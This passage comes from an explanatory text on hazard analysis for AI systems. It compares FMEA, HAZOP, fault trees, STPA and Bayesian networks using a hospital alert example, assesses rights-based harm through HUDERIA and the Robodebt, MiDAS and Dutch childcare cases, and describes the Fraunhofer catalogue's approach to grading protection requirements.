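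A table avoids the false arithmetic because experts can grade each combination separately. It is still coarse, since 1,000 combinations share three grades, and it can't correct a wrong score or add a failure mode the team forgot. Shebl and colleagues tested for both problems in two English teaching hospitals, where two teams had each analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The hospitals' reporting system contained 22 relevant incidents from three years, and the teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had listed.

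The teams' frequency scores had little relation to the incident reports. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may still be right, because staff report only some of the errors they notice. Missing the omitted doses is harder to excuse, because the teams could have found them by reading the hospitals' own records first.

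### Guide words: HAZOP

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) gives analysts a fixed set of words to prompt their imagination. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, describe it as widely used in the process industries, such as chemicals. The analysts choose one flow, which in a chemical plant might be the liquid in a pipe, and write down what it should do. They then combine this intention with each guide word and ask what could cause such a deviation, what would follow and what would stop it. In the hospital, the flow could be the lactate results on their way to the alert software:

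| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No result arrives | The software fills in an average and sees no danger |
| Less | The figure is nine times too low | The model overlooks a patient in shock |
| Part of | The number arrives without its unit | The software assumes the old unit |
| As well as | One message contains two patients' results | The alert names the wrong patient |
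| Reverse | Results arrive with the newest first | A worsening patient seems to improve |
| Other than | Another test arrives under the lactate code | The risk score is meaningless |
| Late | The result arrives after four hours | The alert comes after the collapse |

Most of these deviations are missing from the FMEA extract above, and a programmer can guard against several of them with little effort, for instance by rejecting any number without a unit. Analysts have to interpret the words somewhat when the flow is a model's output, since "less" could mean lower risk scores for everyone or fewer alerts for one group of patients. They examine one flow at a time, so they can easily miss harm that requires two small deviations at once.

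### Back from a harm: fault trees

In a *fault tree*, the team writes the unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes. For the hospital, that event could be that nobody recognises a deteriorating patient within an hour. For this to happen, the alert has to stay silent and the nurse has to miss the signs on her round. The team joins these two events with an AND gate, which requires both. The alert can stay silent because the model misjudges the patient, the laboratory data are corrupt or the server is down. Any one of these causes is enough, so the team joins them with an OR gate.

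If the team knows the probabilities, it can calculate upwards. Suppose that for a given deteriorating patient the model misses the case with probability 0.30, the data are corrupt with probability 0.01 and the server is down with probability 0.003. If these events are independent, the alert stays silent with probability

1 − 0.70 × 0.99 × 0.997 ≈ 0.31.

If the nurse misses one in ten such patients, the probability of the top event is 0.31 × 0.10, or about 3 percent. The hospital can compare this with its target. It can also see that a more reliable server would hardly help, because the model's own misses account for most of the risk.

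That result depends on the nurse being as attentive as she was before the alert existed. If she has come to rely on it and misses three in ten patients when it does not fire, the figure rises to about 9 percent. The safeguards can also fail together. If her screen shows the lactate value without a unit, and she and the model both treat the 4 as reassuring, the change of units defeats both safeguards. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several components or safeguards fail from one shared cause. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event. A set with only one cause is usually the most urgent to remove.

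The probabilities in an event tree are its least reliable part when the system uses AI. A server's failure rate is fairly stable, but the share of patients that a model misses depends on the ward, as the varying results of Epic's sepsis model showed. A tree with a single probability for "model misses the patient" is valid only for the place and period in which that probability was measured.

### When no part has failed: STPA

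*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Its main guide is *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). A *controller*, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a *process model*, which represents the state of that process. If the model is wrong, the controller can do something dangerous even when every part works. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose software worked as designed but disabled the thruster while the craft was still in the air, because its process model wrongly indicated that the craft was on the ground.

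The method has four steps. On the hospital alert they run as follows.

The team first names the *losses* that people want to avoid, such as a death or a delay for other patients. Losses can also include discrimination and other harm to people's rights. The team then derives hazards from the losses. In this example, the hazard is that a deteriorating patient is without medical attention. The team inverts each hazard into a constraint, in this case that a doctor must see every deteriorating patient within 30 minutes.

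The second step is to draw the control structure. The software alerts the nurse, the nurse calls a doctor, and the doctor treats the patient. Vital signs and test results flow back. The drawing also includes the people who set the alert threshold, the laboratory and the hospital's management.

In the third step, the team looks for *unsafe control actions*. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, distinguishes four types, which for the action "send an alert" could be:

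- The software sends no alert when a patient needs one.
- It sends an alert that does harm, for example by calling the only nurse away from a sicker patient.
- It sends the alert too late, or so early that the nurse finds nothing wrong and trusts the next alert less.
- It stops alerting too soon, while the patient is still waiting for help.

Finally, the team works out *loss scenarios* that explain how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose nurses complained about repeated alerts, so the software now mutes alerts about a patient for six hours after a nurse presses "seen". A nurse presses the button and phones the doctor, who is in surgery and promises to come later. The patient gets worse, but the software sends nothing, because its designers assumed that someone would be treating him once a nurse had pressed "seen". The nurse takes the silence to mean that he is stable, and the doctor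 expects a second call if he isn't. The patient goes untreated even though the phone, the software and the model have all met their specifications.

An FMEA of the components would probably not include this scenario, because the muting is a feature, not a fault. The remedy is to end the muting when the vital signs worsen, or to continue the alerts until a doctor records an examination. STPA also leads to a different remedy for the change of units. The FMEA listed the laboratory's decision as a cause and a check on the data as a remedy. The control structure shows that no information flows from the laboratory to the people who maintain the alert, so the hospital could require the laboratory to tell them before it changes anything.

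*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) makes the last step more systematic by sorting scenarios into four classes according to which part of the control loop is unsafe. In the hospital, the software could make a poor decision despite having good data, or its decision could be unsafe only because the data were bad. A correct alert could also fail to reach the nurse, or reach her without leading to treatment.

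STPA is laborious. It also does not estimate likelihood, so a team that finds 40 unsafe control actions has to decide by other means which to tackle first. Berger's *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, therefore offers optional extensions to the basic method.

### Does FMEA suit AI?

Khlaaf argues that engineers should not use FMEA to measure the safety of an AI system. The method comes from hardware, where each part has a clear function and fails at random, for example when radiation damages a circuit. Engineers can measure how often such parts fail and how long repairs take. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and recur until someone changes the design. Developers decide how a model learns but not exactly what it learns, so even a careful design process does not determine how it will behave. Khlaaf also objects that a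 list of component failures omits behaviour that emerges only when components interact. She would keep FMEA for hardware, as part of an assessment of the whole system, and use methods such as STPA to analyse interactions between components.

The hospital's score of 3 for a change of units illustrates her point about rates. A laboratory plans such a change rather than making it at random, so the team would learn more by phoning to ask whether one is planned than from any statistic.

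Gutfraind and Bier accept that the numbers are a problem, but they draw a different conclusion. In a full probabilistic analysis, the yearly risk is

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ,

where each f is the yearly frequency of a harmful event and each c its consequence. To calculate R, the analysts need a complete list of events and an estimate for each. Gutfraind and Bier consider this impractical for systems built on language models, especially when attackers adapt to the defences. They recommend FMECA, HAZOP and fault trees as qualitative tools for thinking ahead, along with more than a hundred other strategies from fields such as nuclear engineering and medicine. When a project team reviewed that catalogue for ways to reduce a language model's false statements, it judged 15 percent of the strategies to be highly promising and new to the project. That is some evidence that borrowed methods can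 suggest new ideas, though not that they prevent accidents.

Others have extended the method to cover what the hardware version leaves out. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" whose failure modes include drift, changes in the format of data from other software, unclear responsibility for raising an alarm, and users who trust the system too much. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) offers a checklist of root causes, such as biased training data, that developers can work through as they build the system. It sorts the causes by the stage of development at which they arise, the kind of remedy they need, and whether they concern the software or its wider use. Such a checklist might have reminded the antibiotic teams of omitted doses, but it can include only known causes.

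Khlaaf's criticism applies most strongly to the occurrence score and to presenting a finished table as proof of safety. It applies less to the rest of the table, because the team can write down "laboratory changes its units" and trace the effects without knowing how often this happens. An FMEA can also cover interactions if the team includes a function such as "the laboratory announces changes". But the method does not prompt the team to include it, whereas anyone who draws a control structure will notice the missing arrow in the diagram. Khlaaf's own proposal has a similar problem, because it rates each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity but does not say how to determine the probability for an AI system.

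### Trials on machine-learning products

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct comparison of FMEA and STPA, using a product that generates pictures from text for artists. The researchers first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such models. They then applied both methods to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with text and image filters, and the artists' use of the product. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

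For the data stage, FMEA produced 22 failure modes, 12 of which had clear social or ethical implications. STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. The equal totals mean little, because both lists came from brainstorming and neither was complete. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text could also remove new English words, a problem Rismani and colleagues had not found in earlier work. Such words often originate in marginalised groups, so the product might not recognise words used by artists from those groups. STPA also showed that the staff responsible for ethics might deliver their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

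This supports the claim that STPA draws attention to organisations as well as software. It is weak evidence about which method finds more, because the same person led both analyses and no one on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The study also did not compare the lists with what later went wrong in a real product.

There is little evidence of actual benefit from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months to the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have allowed Google to prevent at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but it is a judgement made in hindsight, and the pilot did not examine the errors of a learned model.

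Practitioners' views are also preliminary. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They commented on each method after a five-minute introduction, which used a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. One obstacle was language. A product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm while engineers often think in terms of failure. An earlier study that the paper cites, based on eight interviews, concluded that existing hazard analysis tools were not ready for machine learning, and that a fast pace of work and a lack of incentives made them hard to introduce.

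### Language models as analysts' aids

If time is the main obstacle, a language model could do some of the work. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and used the model to help merge the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One hazard they would not have anticipated themselves was that the chatbot might send people to ecologically sensitive areas.

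The analysis also improved a safeguard. Hong and colleagues had planned a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, but they found in the later steps that nobody was assigned to look at it regularly, and that staff might stop looking if they received too many notifications. They then assigned someone to check in with the operator every month.

A list of 1,159 hazards can also make the important ones hard to find. Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three of the 50 merged hazards, and they warn that developers may rely too much on the model or produce a superficial analysis. Their paper demonstrates the method on one example and doesn't compare it with the work of experienced analysts. When Gutfraind and Bier asked a model to match risk strategies to a project, most of its suggestions were infeasible or too complex, but some were interesting.

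*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models completed STPA tasks with a high degree of accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had built. A high score on such a test shows that the model can reproduce good work, but not that it would find a hazard the engineers missed, which is what a hospital would most want from a second analyst. Newer models are more capable than GPT-4o and may well do better, but testing this requires cases where someone knows which hazards later caused harm.

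Machine learning can also produce the scores. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews systems that predict risk priority numbers (RPNs) or classify failures, and credits them with greater consistency. However, a model that learns to predict the RPNs experts would have given also reproduces the faulty multiplication, and its precision may make the result look more objective than it is.

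### Updating the risk in operation

An FMEA or a fault tree describes a system as the team understood it at the time of the analysis. With a *Bayesian network*, the team can revise its estimate as new evidence arrives. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables whose arrows point to it.

For the hospital alert, suppose that the laboratory data are corrupt on one day in a thousand. A monitor gives a warning on 95 percent of those days and on 1 percent of all other days. After a warning, the probability of corrupt data is

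(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087.

The risk has risen from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, which might justify a phone call to the laboratory but not switching off the alert. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates also gives a warning, the risk rises to about 90 percent, and the ward should stop relying on the alert.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues built such a network for their simulated convoy of vehicles. A monitor called SafeML compares each camera image with the training images using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values must be shifted to match another. It then draws repeated random samples to estimate how often a distance at least that large occurs by chance, which is the p-value. According to the paper's formula, the monitor flags an image as unreliable if the p-value for red, green or blue is 0.01 or less, although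 the accompanying text describes the rule inconsistently. If the three colours varied independently, the monitor would flag about 3 percent of ordinary images (1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03). Colours in a picture tend to vary together, so the true share is probably lower.

The network combines this flag with the sign the classifier recognised, the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensor data. It then selects one of six states. In "fully safe", the vehicle drives normally. In "high risk", it may brake hard. In "critical ML failure", it stops relying on the sign classifier and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

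This addresses part of Khlaaf's objection, because the estimate no longer depends on a single failure rate for the model. But the monitor detects only unusual images, so it gives no warning when the classifier misreads an ordinary sign. Someone also has to supply the probabilities that link a flag to a dangerous state, and a new system may have little data for estimating them.

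## How is a failure assessed when it harms people's rights?

A severity scale for physical injury suits the hospital alert, but it is of little help with software that decides who gets unemployment benefit. A team that scored only bodily harm would put a wrongful refusal near the bottom, even though the applicant may lose her home. If the software also wrongly accuses her of fraud, she may face a penalty, and her next employer may learn of the accusation. A wrongful refusal, accusation or exclusion can violate a person's rights even if it causes no physical harm.

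People can suffer this harm without knowing it. A job applicant rejected by a filter gets the same email as other rejected applicants and cannot tell that the filter misread his CV. Even people who know they are accused often don't contest it. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to find fraud. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), appeals settled 4,955 fraud findings from that period, while in 62,784 other cases the accused never appealed. Only about 7 percent of the findings had therefore led to an appeal. When the agency re-examined the uncontested findings, it reversed about 70 percent of them, so the small number of appeals was not a sign of accuracy.

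### A fraud screen that seems to work

Suppose a benefit office runs 100,000 claims through a fraud screen, and 1 percent of them are fraudulent. The screen's *sensitivity*, the share of fraudulent claims that it flags, is 90 percent. Its *specificity*, the share of honest claims that it leaves alone, is 95 percent. It then flags

0.90 × 1,000 = 900 fraudulent claims and 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950 honest ones.

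Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, about 15 percent, are correct. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so most flags are false even though the screen wrongly flags only a small share of honest claims.

Now let the specificity slip to 90 percent, perhaps because a large employer has changed the format of its payroll data.

| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 900 | 900 |
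| Fraudulent claims missed | 100 | 100 |
| Honest claims flagged | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 8% |

The number of honest people under suspicion has doubled, but the office would see little sign of it. The screen still catches nine in ten frauds. If the office measures success by the money it demands back, the screen seems to have improved, because demands sent to honest people count towards the total. If 7 percent of the newly accused appeal, as in Michigan, the office receives only about 350 extra appeals among 100,000 claims.

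Checking a random sample of flags would reveal the drop in specificity. If an experienced clerk thoroughly investigates 200 flags, she should find about 31 real frauds at the original specificity and about 17 at the lower one, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce. The office has to pay for this check while nothing seems wrong.

### Scale, scope and remediability

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, whose commentary appears in Shift's *Pillar 2*, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, scope and "irremediable character". Even a firm of five people that sells a fraud-screening tool to a national agency needs precautions that match the harm its product can do.

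The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, adapts these ideas to AI in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). In this method, *scale* is the seriousness of the harm. *Scope* covers how many people the harm affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. *Remediability*, which HUDERIA calls reversibility, is how far those people can return to their previous position or an equivalent one. Assessors estimate probability separately.

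The scale of a harm depends on the person affected as well as on the error. If a benefit arrives two weeks late, a claimant with savings may hardly notice, while one without savings misses a rent payment. Under HUDERIA, assessors therefore ask who would suffer each harm most severely.

HUDERIA uses "exposure" for the share of a group that a system harms. Suppose that, at the fraud screen's original specificity, 9,900 of the 99,000 honest claimants do casual work, and the screen flags 23 percent of them but only 3 percent of the other honest claimants. It then flags 2,277 casual workers and 2,673 others. The total is still 4,950, but nearly one in four honest casual workers is now under suspicion.

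Harm becomes harder to remedy the longer it continues. If an office stops a payment by mistake and restores it within three days, it does little lasting damage. If it takes a year, the claimant may have borrowed at high interest or lost her flat, and paying the arrears will not get the flat back. FMEA scores the difficulty of detection separately from severity, but the two are hard to separate for harm to rights, because an error discovered late may no longer be repairable.

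### Assessing the screen before anyone uses it

HUDERIA is voluntary guidance with four elements, which an organisation can adapt or reorder. For the fraud screen they might run as follows.

The office begins with a context-based risk analysis. It describes what the screen is for, who could be affected and which features of the data, the model and the office itself make harm more likely. It then initially estimates the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each possible harm. At this stage, the office also asks what HUDERIA calls "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all. These include whether more clerks or a clearer claim form would solve the problem with less risk, whether the data are good enough and whether the office can afford the safeguards. The assessment can end here if the likely harm is insignificant, and it ends here if the office drops the screen as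 incompatible with human rights.

Next, the office consults the people the screen could affect, especially those with little influence over its design. A casual worker could explain that her pay comes in irregular lumps, which a programmer with a monthly salary might never consider. The office uses what it learns to examine how each harm could arise and to revise its estimates.

The last element is a plan for dealing with the harms, using four options in order of preference: avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate. The office could avoid wrongful accusations by using the screen only to select claims for a friendly reminder. If it insists on investigations, it can mitigate the harm by continuing to pay people while it checks. Restoring means returning a wrongly accused person to her former position. Compensation is for harm that the office can't undo. The office repeats the exercise when the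 data, the law or the claimants change.

HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the four estimates. The Council of Europe leaves the method to the authorities or the project team, but suggests that they consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. This flexibility avoids multiplying ranks as if they were measured quantities, but it also makes it easy for an office that wants its screen approved to assess it too leniently.

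A *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which EU law requires of some deployers, covers many of the same topics but considers each right separately. The assessors describe how the office will use the system, how often and for how long. They identify the groups the system may affect and how it could harm each one. They then set out who will supervise it and what the office will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. For the fraud screen, the rights would include social assistance, data protection, equal treatment and access to an effective remedy.

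Lawyers usually add a test of *proportionality* for any right that the system restricts. The restriction must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, no milder measure should achieve that aim equally well, and the burden on people must not be excessive. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but stopping payment based only on a flag would probably fail the test, because the office could ask for payslips first. The test can rule out a practice even when its error rates are low. An honest assessment of Australia's Robodebt scheme would have found that it failed this test.

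### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated system for recovering overpaid social security benefits. In Australia, many benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's data showed only totals for longer periods, usually a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software divided a person's annual pay by 26 and compared the result with the earnings they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the software inferred that the person had undeclared income. The person could send evidence to rebut this, but if that failed, the agency demanded repayment.

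For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in total, and then lose her job. She claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. The software spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year and calculates that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000. The same calculation gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage. Robodebt was therefore a partial failure that affected people with irregular work, who are common among benefit claimants.

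The Robodebt software ran as programmed, but the rule it applied was wrong. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the finding of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, that it was a "system of business rules". It had no learned model that could drift or misread an input. A single payslip from a casual worker could have exposed the error, but nobody checked during the online phase. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission as saying there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them.

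The agency instead left it to the people accused of owing money to find its mistakes. Some debts went back to the tax year 2010–11, so people had to produce payslips several years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain why or how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no telephone number. Some recipients could not respond because of disability or distress. The agency had markers on file that should have exempted vulnerable people or got them extra help, but staff applied them inconsistently and the markers often lapsed.

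According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The court declared such a debt invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, without other evidence that the person had earned a constant income.

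Several safeguards could have stopped the scheme earlier. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The agency paused the system in January 2017 after public criticism. In April, the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that the system complied with the law, and it resumed. More than two years later, in September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

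In 2021 the Federal Court saw little evidence that senior officials had known the system was unlawful, but much more emerged later. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people and concluded that the admissible evidence would not support criminal charges. An impact assessment might not have helped, because officials who withhold legal advice from an Ombudsman can also withhold it from an assessor.

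Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected income averaging in many cases. Those claimants won, but the agency kept applying the rule to everyone else.

The government has since cancelled the debts and repaid what it collected. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, which brought the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Some of the harm is irreversible. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme caused at least three known suicides. A team that classed the error as purely financial would have missed this harm.

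### Fixed rules in Michigan and a learned model in the Netherlands

MiDAS also applied rules that people had programmed. Its best-known error rate, 93 percent, was reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and comes from a review of only some of the cases. The agency's final review covered all the uncontested cases and gave lower figures. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 cases that the computer had initiated and investigators had handled. The two groups may have differed from the start, so the gap does not measure the benefit of human review. Still, the reversals in the second group show that a person's involvement did not guarantee a sound decision.

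The agency adds that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. Michigan's penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment, so someone who had received US$1,000 too much owed US$1,000 if it was an honest mistake and US$5,000 if it was fraud. Government Technology reports that the state also took money from people's wages and seized their tax refunds. Officials would neither confirm nor deny that the trouble began with the transfer of data from a 30-year-old mainframe.

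Poor notice partly explains why so few people appealed. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified those it accused, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) adds that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

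In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a model trained on past applications to estimate which new ones were likely to contain errors. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores, without knowing why the scores were high. The model influenced who came under scrutiny, but much of the damage came afterwards, from people applying a harsh rule. Parents who could not prove a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the allowance for the whole year. The highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019. Some cases had nothing to do with the model, because investigators suspected everyone who used a particular childcare agency. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

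A lawyer can test a fixed rule like Robodebt's on a few awkward cases before launch, such as a woman who worked for half the year. For a learned model, the team has to compare error rates across groups and repeat the comparison as the data change. A claimant is also worse off with a learned model, because she can refute a wrong income figure but not a risk score whose reasons even the official cannot see.

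### Should anyone put a score on a right?

Some lawyers and human rights advocates reject the use of risk scores for harms to rights. They argue that a right limits what others may do to a person, even when many people would gain from ignoring it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which beat any card of another suit. A risk score treats a wrongful accusation as a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh. An office could then decide that recovering money from 900 fraudsters justifies 4,950 false accusations, without giving the people it accused any say in the decision.

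This criticism partly applies to HUDERIA, because its early stage includes weighing a system's benefits against its risks. But that stage separately considers whether the use is incompatible with human rights. If it is, the office can reject the system without that weighing. The Council of Europe also advises taking legal obligations into account when planning safeguards, and prefers avoiding harm to compensating people for it afterwards.

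Defenders of scoring reply that using scores to rank precautions does not license the violation. An office with two people to work on a dozen possible harms must start somewhere, and scale, scope and remediability give it reasons to deal with wrongful evictions before confusing letters. Refusing to rank the harms would not protect anyone's rights better, because the office would still work on some harms before others, only without explaining why.

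The reply is convincing if the office settles what is lawful before it calculates any score. A debt without a legal basis is then forbidden, however much money it brings in and however low its score. False flags remain difficult because every useful fraud screen flags some honest people. Whether a false flag violates a right depends largely on what the office does next. Most people can reasonably bear a short letter asking for a payslip, but not a demand for A$4,000 backed by a debt collector.

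### Stopping the decisions and undoing the harm

When a hospital alert fails, nurses watch the patients themselves. When a benefit office's fraud detection system fails, the office should stop acting on its flags but keep paying claimants. Switching off the whole payment system would harm every claimant instead of only the falsely accused. The office should also suspend debt collection in cases already flagged, because each week of collection makes the harm harder to repair.

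Clerks can then review the flagged cases, if there are enough clerks. At half an hour per case, 5,850 flags take 2,925 hours to review and 10,800 take 5,400, so a fault that doubles the false accusations also nearly doubles the work. The clerks need access to the original evidence and the authority to overturn the result, and they have to resist deferring to the computer.

People accused of owing a debt need a letter that states the disputed amount, the period and the source of the data, and explains how to object. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people a clear path to review and a plain explanation of how any automated decision works, and publishing the underlying rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also advised the agency not to start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows this.

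When an appeal exposes an error, the agency should also correct other decisions with the same error. The Royal Commission proposed a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal rulings with wider legal significance. It also proposed publishing important first-instance decisions on social security. If a claimant showed that averaging had produced her debt, the agency could search its records for everyone in the same position. It can do this only if it has kept the data and the version of the rules used for each decision.

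The office should trace the people it owes and repay them without waiting for each to apply, since many do not know that they were wronged. Michigan's agency began refunding more than US$20.8 million after its review. If the office treats compensation for wrongly claimed debts as ordinary income, the payment could reduce the recipient's next benefit. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports on planned legislation that would exempt Robodebt compensation from tax and from the income test for benefits.

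## How does the criticality of a use set the level of protection?

A team that knows how a wrong output can harm people still has to decide how much protection is enough. Engineers and standards bodies have devised several schemes for grading the criticality of a use, and lawmakers have added risk classes. The engineering schemes differ most in the factors that determine the grade.

### Two grades in the Fraunhofer catalogue

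Poretschkin and colleagues begin with a "protection requirements analysis". Assessors consider six aspects of trustworthiness: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each, they estimate the damage a malfunction could do, then grade the protection requirement as low, medium or high. If the grade is low, they don't examine that aspect further. For example, software that inspects car bodies in a factory may not need a fairness assessment, because it doesn't process personal data or make decisions about people.

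Robustness belongs to reliability. Assessors grade the protection needed for reliability by the greatest damage that wrong outputs could do "without deliberate subsequent human revision". The grade is high if a wrong output can cause bodily injury or major financial damage, as in pedestrian detection, automated lending decisions or recommendations for medical treatment. It is medium if the worst result is a moderate financial loss, as when a route planner wastes fuel or a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into the furniture. A car and a robot vacuum cleaner both have to detect obstacles, but the car gets the higher grade because its errors can injure people.

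Poretschkin and colleagues have no low level of protection for reliability. They argue that if wrong outputs did practically no damage, a program that produced random outputs would do just as well, and there would be nothing worth assessing. The argument works because they count lost earnings and a damaged reputation as damage. Random word suggestions, for example, injure nobody, but customers would soon stop buying the product.

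Assessors go through the same list of reliability risks whether the grade is medium or high. The catalogue sets no minimum accuracy for either grade, because a figure that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. The grade matters later, when developers justify their targets and assessors judge the remaining risk. It also gives little guidance on harm to rights. The catalogue's general definition of damage includes non-material damage, so a wrongful accusation of fraud should count, but the reliability table covers only injury and financial loss. Assessors therefore have to decide for themselves how such an accusation compares with a moderate financial loss.

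### From a disturbance to a residual risk

Suppose a hospital wants software that turns a doctor's spoken prescription into text. If it transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", a patient could be injured, so the protection requirement is high.

The developers first list the disturbances they expect, such as rattling trolleys, colleagues talking, poor microphones and a network that drops parts of words. They estimate how often each will occur, how strong it will be and what damage it could cause. They then set the application boundary, here as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the voice with that of the background noise. They might choose 10 decibels, at which the voice is ten times as powerful as the noise. The software should transcribe speech above that ratio, and a safeguard has to intercept anything below it.

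The next step is to set objectives, which define when the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can test an objective such as "wrong doses should almost never reach the pharmacy", so the developers translate it into *target intervals*, ranges in which the measured performance must lie. For example, they could require the correct dose in at least 99.9 percent of recordings above 20 decibels and 99.5 percent of those between 10 and 20. The targets may vary with the disturbance, but the developers must justify each one.

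They can take measures in four places:

- In the data, they collect recordings with many kinds of ward noise. Variety matters, because a model can overfit to the disturbances in its training set. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that an image model trained on pictures turned by 90 degrees may still fail at 45.
- In the model, they choose training methods that make it less sensitive to noise.
- In the embedding, they add a program that compares each dose with the usual range for the drug and asks the doctor to confirm an unusual one.
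- In operation, they measure the noise and reject any recording below 10 decibels.

For inputs beyond the boundary, the assessors examine both a random output and the worst possible one. If the microphone picks up a conversation at the next bed, a random output would be gibberish, which a pharmacist would reject, while the worst output would be a clear prescription meant for somebody else.

The residual risk is the risk that remains after all these steps. If doctors dictate 400 doses a day in the noisier range and the software just meets its target of 99.5 percent, it gets two doses wrong every day. If the range check catches three in four of these, about 180 wrong doses a year still reach the pharmacy. An assessor could hardly accept this for a use with a high protection requirement, even though the software meets its target. The developers would have to tighten the target or add a measure,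 such as requiring doctors to confirm every dose on the screen.

### Rules borrowed from information security

The first grading step comes from IT-Grundschutz ("baseline IT protection"), a method for securing an organisation's information. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2017) published the current version, Standard 200-2. Staff start with business processes and work down to the computers and rooms that support them, grading each one's need for confidentiality, integrity and availability as normal, high or very high. Three rules help them grade a system that serves several purposes.

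Under the *maximum principle*, a system gets the grade of the worst damage it can contribute to. A server that holds both the canteen menu and the patient records needs the level of protection required for the records. Under the *cumulation* rule, staff raise the grade if many small instances of damage on one system could add up to major damage. Under the *distribution* rule, they may lower it for a component that performs only a minor part of an important task, or whose work other components can take over.

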